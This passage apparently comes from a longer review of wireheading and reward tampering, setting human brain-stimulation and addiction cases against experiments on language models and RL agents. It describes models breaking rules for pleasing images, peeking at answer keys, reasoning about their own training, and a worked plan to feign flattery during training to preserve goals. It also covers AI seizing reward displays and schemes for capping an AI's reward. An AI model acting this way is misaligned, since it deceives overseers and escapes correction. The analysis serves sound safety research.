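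Some conversations used placebo tools that did nothing. The smaller model chose unpleasant states about three times as often with the real tools as with the placebos, so the real tools' effects influenced what it did next. The larger model showed no clear difference. The smaller model's behavior doesn't look much like that of an agent seeking the most pleasant state available, but Black and Bloom couldn't explain its choices.

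The results most relevant to prior goals came from about 1,000 runs on school maths problems, in which the models had the option of using a smaller set of tools but never did. If the runs were independent, the formula we applied to the pain patients gives a true rate of use below about 0.3%. When the experimenters required the models to use a tool, the smaller model's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points and the larger one's barely changed. A model trying to solve the problems correctly was therefore right not to use the tools.

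Black and Bloom also made the work frustrating. A simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, even correct ones, and some of the problems were impossible. The smaller model used a tool in about 10% of runs when the user was neutral or aggressive, but in up to 68% when the user was sarcastic. The larger model stayed below 10% throughout. The smaller model most often chose "focused", which could have helped with the task, but its second most common choice was "dumbed_down", which it had never chosen when exploring freely.

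Black and Bloom suggest that "dumbed_down" might act as an off switch for a model under pressure. But the menu for these tasks was much shorter than the one for free exploration, and it held mostly productivity tools, plus "dumbed_down" and one other deliberately odd choice, so an odd choice was more likely. A model also picks its first tool by name, before any tool has affected it. A sarcastic user may just prompt it to play a fed-up character.

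The maths results are weak evidence for goal retention. A model trained to answer maths questions may ignore an unfamiliar tool even if it has no goal to protect, because its training never led it to use one. In the frustrating runs, choosing "focused" is also compatible with goal retention, but choosing "dumbed_down" is harder to reconcile with it, unless the model had stopped trying to solve the problem.

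Most of these experiments took place over two or three days, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. But the contrast with Africa and Ting's models is what we would expect if it matters whether a model gets access during or after training. It doesn't prove that the timing was responsible, because the two studies also used different models and tasks, and only one let the models control their reward. A fairer test would give one copy of a model a tool that raises its reward during training and give another copy the same tool only afterward.

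### Images made to please a model

Other models chose to return to an altered state even though their weights were fixed. In *AI Wellbeing*, a study from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the inputs that language models like best. They repeatedly asked a model to choose between two items and scored each item based on its choices. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to raise its score. The resulting "euphoric" images look like static to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas and smiling families.

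*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed guide to the study, describes a test in which models chose repeatedly among four options that looked alike. One led to the euphoric images, another to pleasant ordinary pictures, another to unpleasant ordinary pictures, and the last to images optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. Each model had to try every option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

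The models had to discover which option led to the euphoric images, so they were learning from earlier rounds of the conversation. An agent with fixed weights can therefore return to something it has just tried, but it can't carry that preference into a new conversation unless it had the preference before the first one.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter overstates the result when it calls this "addiction-like behavior", as does *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), a report in Fortune that describes human-like levels of addiction. The models had to choose one of the four options in every round and had no other work to neglect, much like Bishop's patient with his lever and button. To learn whether the images could displace a goal, the experimenters would have had to give the models a task on which each look reduced their progress.

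The researchers had also designed the images to win comparisons, so the images were bound to have an advantage. But they had other effects that they weren't designed to have. Models' average rating of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a scale of 1 to 7, and their writing became more cheerful. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, maths and programming didn't fall noticeably. This is some evidence against the idea that a very pleasing input makes a model stop working, although the tests measured ability, not whether the model would start a job without being asked.

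When Ren and colleagues offered euphoric images as a reward for carrying out unsafe requests, models complied slightly more often, usually by less than 5 percentage points and rarely by more than 10. The promise of another image therefore overrode a rule the model normally followed only occasionally. This result is closer to goal retention than the result of the four-option test.

### What a repeated choice measures

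A model that picks the same option 82 times out of 100 may simply have a preference, without anything like pleasure. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) makes this objection in *Do bots feel bad?* to three recent studies, including the one by Ren and colleagues. He asks whether they have found "functional valence", meaning internal states that function as pleasure and displeasure whether or not anyone consciously feels them. He thinks the evidence could also reflect preferences, judgements about what is good or bad, or role-play.

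Ren and colleagues mainly asked the model which of two experiences had made it "more happy / less sad". Williams points out that this wording assumes the model can be happy, and so may lead it to play a character who can. In the same study, models with a tool for ending conversations were more likely to end those with low happiness scores. Williams notes that a model that has learned to avoid inappropriate topics might both end such conversations and report being sad about them, without any feeling causing both.

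Williams also notes that none of the three studies tested whether models act to change their own internal states, which is the evidence he wants. Pain makes someone drop a hot pan, but it can also make them take a painkiller, which relieves the pain without changing the outside world.

Black and Bloom's tools come closer to providing it, since using one changes only the model's internal state. But in their placebo conversations, models often acted drunk or drugged after taking something that had no effect, which supports Williams's worry about role-play. A model that uses a tool after a sarcastic comment might likewise be imitating characters in novels who respond to such comments by drinking.

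Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic about measuring such states. They suggest checking whether several measures agree, whether the state predicts behaviour in a new setting, and whether a model retrained to be less frustrated still behaves differently when it has the same conversation history as the original. They tried this on the model Gemma 3 27B. Just rejecting its answers made it seem more frustrated on several measures and increased how often it looked at an answer key by 38 percentage points. Retraining reduced its frustration and its rule-breaking.

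That result makes it more plausible that something real changed in Black and Bloom's smaller model when the user kept rejecting its answers. But Jhaveri and colleagues call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that naturally arising states have weaker effects than states that researchers create by steering.

The dispute affects the idleness prediction more than the other two. Redirection requires only that an agent keeps choosing its reward, and 82% is a strong preference whatever its cause. Idleness requires that Bach's AI be satisfied, and if Williams is right, none of the three studies he reviewed has shown that a model can be satisfied.

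### Models that reason about their own training

A model in training might understand that training will change it. On the goal retention view, it should then try to protect its current goals. That would be welcome if those goals were the ones its developers wanted, but the model would have the same reason to protect bad goals.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models sometimes consider how their present behaviour will affect later versions, and in some cases describe these as future versions of themselves. This is closer to Omohundro's argument than ignoring a tool during a maths problem is, but it doesn't on its own show that the models are trying to protect their goals.

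Given the learning equation, a model might try to protect a goal by deliberately acting against it during training. For example, a model that values honesty might be trained with a reward of 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for an honest one. If it flatters half the time, it comes to expect a reward of 0.5. Each flattering answer then earns 0.5 more than expected and each honest one 0.5 less, so training steadily makes the model less honest. If the model deliberately flatters every time, the expected reward rises to 1, r − V becomes 0, and training stops changing the model. After training, the model could try to go back to being honest.

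An agent's plan to stay honest by giving flattering answers during training could easily backfire. While the expected reward is still rising, training strengthens whatever produces those answers. That might be the thought "I am doing this to stay honest", but it might just be a habit of flattery. The agent can therefore keep its reasons for flattering and still lose the honest behaviour it was trying to protect.

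Reasoning about training can also support redirection. OpenAI's alignment researchers describe models that try to work out which behaviour a test rewards and sometimes get it wrong. For example, a model may recognise a safety test but conclude that the test rewards always following instructions, when the model is supposed to refuse dangerous ones. This is a little like Cohen's agent trying to find out where its reward comes from, though the model isn't tampering with anything.

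A model whose goal is reward and a model trying to protect its existing goals may behave identically during training, since both try to do whatever earns the reward. Once the reward stops, their behaviour should differ, because only the second has a reason to return to its earlier behaviour. To test this, researchers would need to know when a model believes it is still in training. OpenAI's researchers found that by the end of one training run, the models' reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether they believed they were in training.

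## How far evidence from patients applies to artificial agents

The AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that people are the best available evidence about how an intelligent learner comes to care about anything. People are real, unlike the idealised agents that theorists tend to start from, so something about how they learn must explain why some of them care about dogs, diamonds or strangers. A woman's genes can't contain a description of her particular children, yet she comes to love them through a fairly crude reward system and a lot of experience.

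Turner and Pope each use an analogy to argue that evidence from humans can apply to artificial agents. Turner imagines an alien who leaves behind a few billion working minds, some of them with our values, but can't remember how its people made them. Turner argues that anyone who wanted to build a mind with our values would start by studying these. Pope adds that the principles of bird flight also apply to aircraft, even though aircraft can lift a ton and no bird can.

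On this argument, we can use evidence from people to understand why a machine might leave its reward alone, but not to estimate how many machines would. Most people who try cocaine never become dependent on it, but that doesn't mean most machines would leave their reward alone. But if people resist because earlier rewards tied their wants to families and work, a machine that learned in a similar way might resist for the same reason.

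Critics object that no machine will have evolved as we did. Turner answers that evolution shaped only how people learn, and that each person forms their own values within a lifetime. But people may also have an innate tendency, produced by evolution, to care about real things more than the sensations they cause. If so, a machine trained only on reward would lack that tendency. We can't settle this without a full account of how human values form, and Turner says he can give only parts of one.

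Another objection is that people's values look stable only because people have little power to change themselves. Contraception let people have sex without having children, and many chose to. Similarly, an AI whose reward is a company's share price might build up the company while the AI was weak, then seize control of the price display once it could. Turner doubts that this describes people well. He asks whether someone choosing among value-changing pills, knowing exactly what each would do, would pick one that made them stop caring about almost everything they had valued.

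Ainslie (2024) argues that because natural selection is slow, people's goals must rest on patterns of reward. In his view, addictions differ from healthy choices only in how their rewards are spread over time. If he is right, human restraint gives us reason to expect a machine to be patient, but not to expect it to keep its goals.

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) used a learning model of human drug addiction to analyse wireheading in programs. This analysis can show when a program would behave like the addict in the model, but it can't show that the model is right about people.

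### What differs, and in which direction

The patients in the clinical cases had usually spent decades forming goals before they gained access to their reward. An agent with access from its first day of training has no previously formed goals to protect, so redirection is more likely than in a patient and goal retention is almost impossible.

Language models fall somewhere in between, because they train on a huge amount of human writing before reinforcement training begins. Turner says he overlooked this in 2022. Children love their friends years before they hear about dopamine, but a language model already has the concept of reward, so reinforcement training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now thinks reward-seeking models are more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training alone to produce one. Byrnes writes a similar dispute between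 an optimist and a pessimist in *Self dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs*. The optimist cites an experiment in which a model seemed to be trying to stay harmless rather than to score well in training, and the pessimist thinks the optimist misreads the result.

An electrode also stimulates only a small part of a circuit that carries many signals. Alexey Turchin, who has written about wireheading as a risk to civilisation, makes this point about the known human cases. Hunger, shame and affection still influenced what patients did, alongside the stimulation. In many programs, all reward passes through a single number, so a button that sets that number leaves no other reward signal to counteract it.

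In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes how someone could deliberately remove the motives that compete with an AI's reward button. They would switch off its other drives, such as curiosity, wipe its learned values, and then press the button a few times. He compares the result to clinical depression, in which people lose interest in everything they used to enjoy, except that the button would still strongly attract the AI. He thinks people with addictions want to stop wanting the drug only because they have other drives, so this AI would have no such wish. Redirection would be much more likely than in any patient. Designers could instead give an agent several separate rewards, but that helps only if no single button reaches them all, and the reset in Metoyer's games reached all of them.

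Tolerance, tiredness and hunger interrupt people's pursuit of direct reward, and these interruptions can look like evidence that people have kept their other goals. Suppose each press of the sorting machine's button gives 20% less reward than the one before, so the first four presses would give 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. If sorting gives 0.6, a machine that looks only one step ahead will go back to sorting after the third press. If a rest restores the button, the machine will return later for a few more presses. An observer would see it sorting steadily and pressing the button occasionally, although reward is its only goal.

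The two patients who kept varying their current suggest that electrical stimulation produces some tolerance, although Turchin says it avoids the tolerance that drugs produce. A program can have a reward that never fades, which would leave it no reason to stop stimulating itself. It would also be more likely to sit idle, because it could set its reward once and leave it. A program that plans ahead would still have a reason to act, since it would need to protect its supply of reward. Designers can build in something like fatigue, as Metoyer did by penalizing each reset, though agents that faced the penalty learned more slowly than agents with no reset.

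Clinicians cap the dose, so patients probably show less redirection than they would with free access. A machine that has no cap, or can get round one, is more likely to redirect its efforts. Byrnes quotes a scheme for making a cap hold from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI would want secret keys, which its owners hand out one at a time and can quickly destroy. The first key would give it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. All the keys after the next one would be worth at most 1% in total, so the AI would gain almost nothing by risking the next key to seize the rest. The scheme deliberately makes the AI impatient, like the sorting machine with a discount factor of 0.5. Byrnes thinks it would work only slightly better than a button on a wall.

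Some of the restraint we see in drug users comes from spouses, employers and courts. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions don't yet constrain AI systems in this way, so a machine might lack that restraint.

Unlike a patient, an artificial agent may be able to copy itself, which favours goal retention. The sorting machine's first press had an expected loss of 3.3, because there was a 50% chance that it would never sort again. If it can make a copy of itself and let the copy press, it might lose only one step's work, or 0.6, and still find out what pressing does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a similar check into simple learning agents. When an agent gets a reward it didn't expect, the program makes two copies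 of the agent. It trains one on the agent's stored experience plus the new event, and the other on the stored experience alone. The program then scores both copies' behaviour by the agent's current values, and discards the event if learning from it leads to a lower score.

An artificial agent might be able to test a change to its reward system before making it, which no patient can do. In *AGI and Wireheading*, Byrnes warns that even a machine's tests would never match reality perfectly. He also notes that people make uncontrolled changes to their own brains all the time, such as when they read a book that argues for nihilism because their book club chose it.

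Patients can't rewrite the rule that produces their reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that always gives the maximum. The strongest version of the prediction that agents will become idle assumes they can make this kind of change. The lack of contentedly idle patients is therefore only weak evidence about a machine that could rewrite its reward function.

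Training can adjust every weight in a network, including those that encode what it learned earlier. Someone with an addiction may still have a family and a job that reward their old goals between doses, while an agent in training gets only the rewards its training provides. The agent's earlier goals are therefore more likely than the person's to disappear altogether, rather than lose out to the new reward for a while. Developers can bring those goals back by restoring a saved version of the network, if they decide to.

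Gradual training also makes goals harder to protect. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent just before and after each update, without training copies further ahead, the check became unreliable. The agent's behaviour changed only after its values had shifted, so by then it approved of the change. Someone who judges each drink by their current tastes could drift in the same way.

Finally, patients are ill and often suffering, so they have more to gain from a button than most people would, and doctors are more likely to publish the dramatic cases. For the sorting machine, the closest equivalent to suffering is getting little reward from its work. If sorting gave a reward of 0.95 per step instead of 0.6, sorting for good would be worth 9.5, more than pressing an unguarded button (6.9) or pressing and guarding it (9), so even a pure reward maximiser would sort. A machine that does well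 at its task is therefore less likely to turn to the button than a desperate patient is. It has more to gain from the button early in training, when it fails at nearly everything.

### Machine counterparts of human treatments

| Change | In people | Nearest machine counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | Self-stimulation through an electrode | Setting its own score, as Africa and Ting's models did | The machine may feel nothing |
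| Changing sensitivity to reward | Dopamine agonists, perhaps semaglutide | Rescaling some rewards | Drugs affect many other things too |
| Changing learned values | Repeated heroin use while on naltrexone | Retraining the network or editing its weights | Doctors can't reset a learned value directly |
| Blocking a reward | Naltrexone | Setting one event's reward to zero, or discarding the experience | A person still remembers what happened |
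| Adding pleasure without adding desire | Possibly a few electrode sites | None known | – |
| Testing a change on a copy | None | Training a copy and scoring its behaviour | – |
| Rewriting the whole reward rule | None | Replacing the reward function | – |

Africa and Ting distinguish wireheading, in which an agent controls the measurement of its own reward, from ordinary exploitation of a badly designed reward. Designers can fix a bad reward by specifying it better, but to prevent wireheading they have to keep the agent from having any control over the measurement. Parkinson's patients who hoard levodopa differ in a similar way from those who gamble while taking a dopamine agonist.

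The table leaves out deterrents such as disulfiram, whose counterpart is a penalty for pressing. Opryshko and colleagues found that discarding a tempting experience worked better than replacing its reward with a punishment. The reason is specific to their method, so the result doesn't favour naltrexone over disulfiram. Punished experiences piled up in the agent's memory and stopped its copies from learning the exploit, so the check no longer showed where the exploit led. Metoyer's agents, which had no such check, did very well with a penalty.

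### Early and late access

Suppose the sorting machine is a simple learner that always chooses the action with the higher learned value, and that its learning speed α is 0.5. We give it the button on its first day, when both actions have a value of 0. It tries each once, which raises the value of sorting to 0.3 and the value of pressing to 0.5. From then on it always presses, so the value of pressing rises to 0.75 and on toward 1, while the value of sorting stays at 0.3 even though sorting is worth 0.6.

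Suppose the machine sorts for a month before it gets the button. Sorting has reached its full value of 0.6 and pressing is still at 0, so the machine keeps sorting. If someone makes it press once, the value of pressing rises to 0.5 and the machine goes back to sorting. A second press raises the value to 0.75, and from then on the machine only presses. If it presses by accident on one step in 20, the second press will take about 40 steps on average. So for this learner, having stable goals before it gets the button delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

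Byrnes expects much the same of a far more capable AI. He says it should already have a good understanding of the world before anyone uses a reward button on it, and that a few presses would then be enough. Getting access late therefore protects an agent much less if someone else presses the button for it, as a doctor does when switching on a patient's current.

Opryshko and colleagues tested late access in seven small tasks. In one, the agent moved a box by stepping on arrows, and its real task was to move the box up. It first practised in a safe version. The full version added a cell that gave a bonus of 5, which the agent could collect repeatedly by pushing the box down. Agents that continued ordinary training learned the exploit despite their earlier practice. Agents that used the copy check kept moving the box up, and across the seven tasks they did about as well as agents trained on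 the true goal.

The agents needed surprisingly little safe practice before the check worked. It did nothing with no practice, worked in some runs after 100 training steps, and worked in all ten runs after 300, although most of those agents hadn't yet mastered the safe version. An agent may be able to protect a goal before the goal is fully formed, at least in a task this simple. But the researchers built the protection in, so the result doesn't show that an agent would develop it on its own.

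The check also depends on an accurate model of the world, as one would expect from Hibbard's argument. In another task, the agent waters tomatoes, and stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The check worked only when the researchers gave the agent a model that still tracked which tomatoes were actually watered after it stepped on the bucket.

The human evidence is most useful for agents that gain access to their own reward after they have formed goals, because every patient and drug user had goals before the first dose. It offers almost nothing on agents that gain access earlier, because nobody has raised a child with a button wired to its reward circuit. For that case, Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can foresee how pressing it would affect it, just as parents would keep cocaine away from a baby.

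Waiting helps only if the agent has learned the right goals in the meantime. Opryshko and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If an agent already valued the boosts, their check would not flag collecting more.
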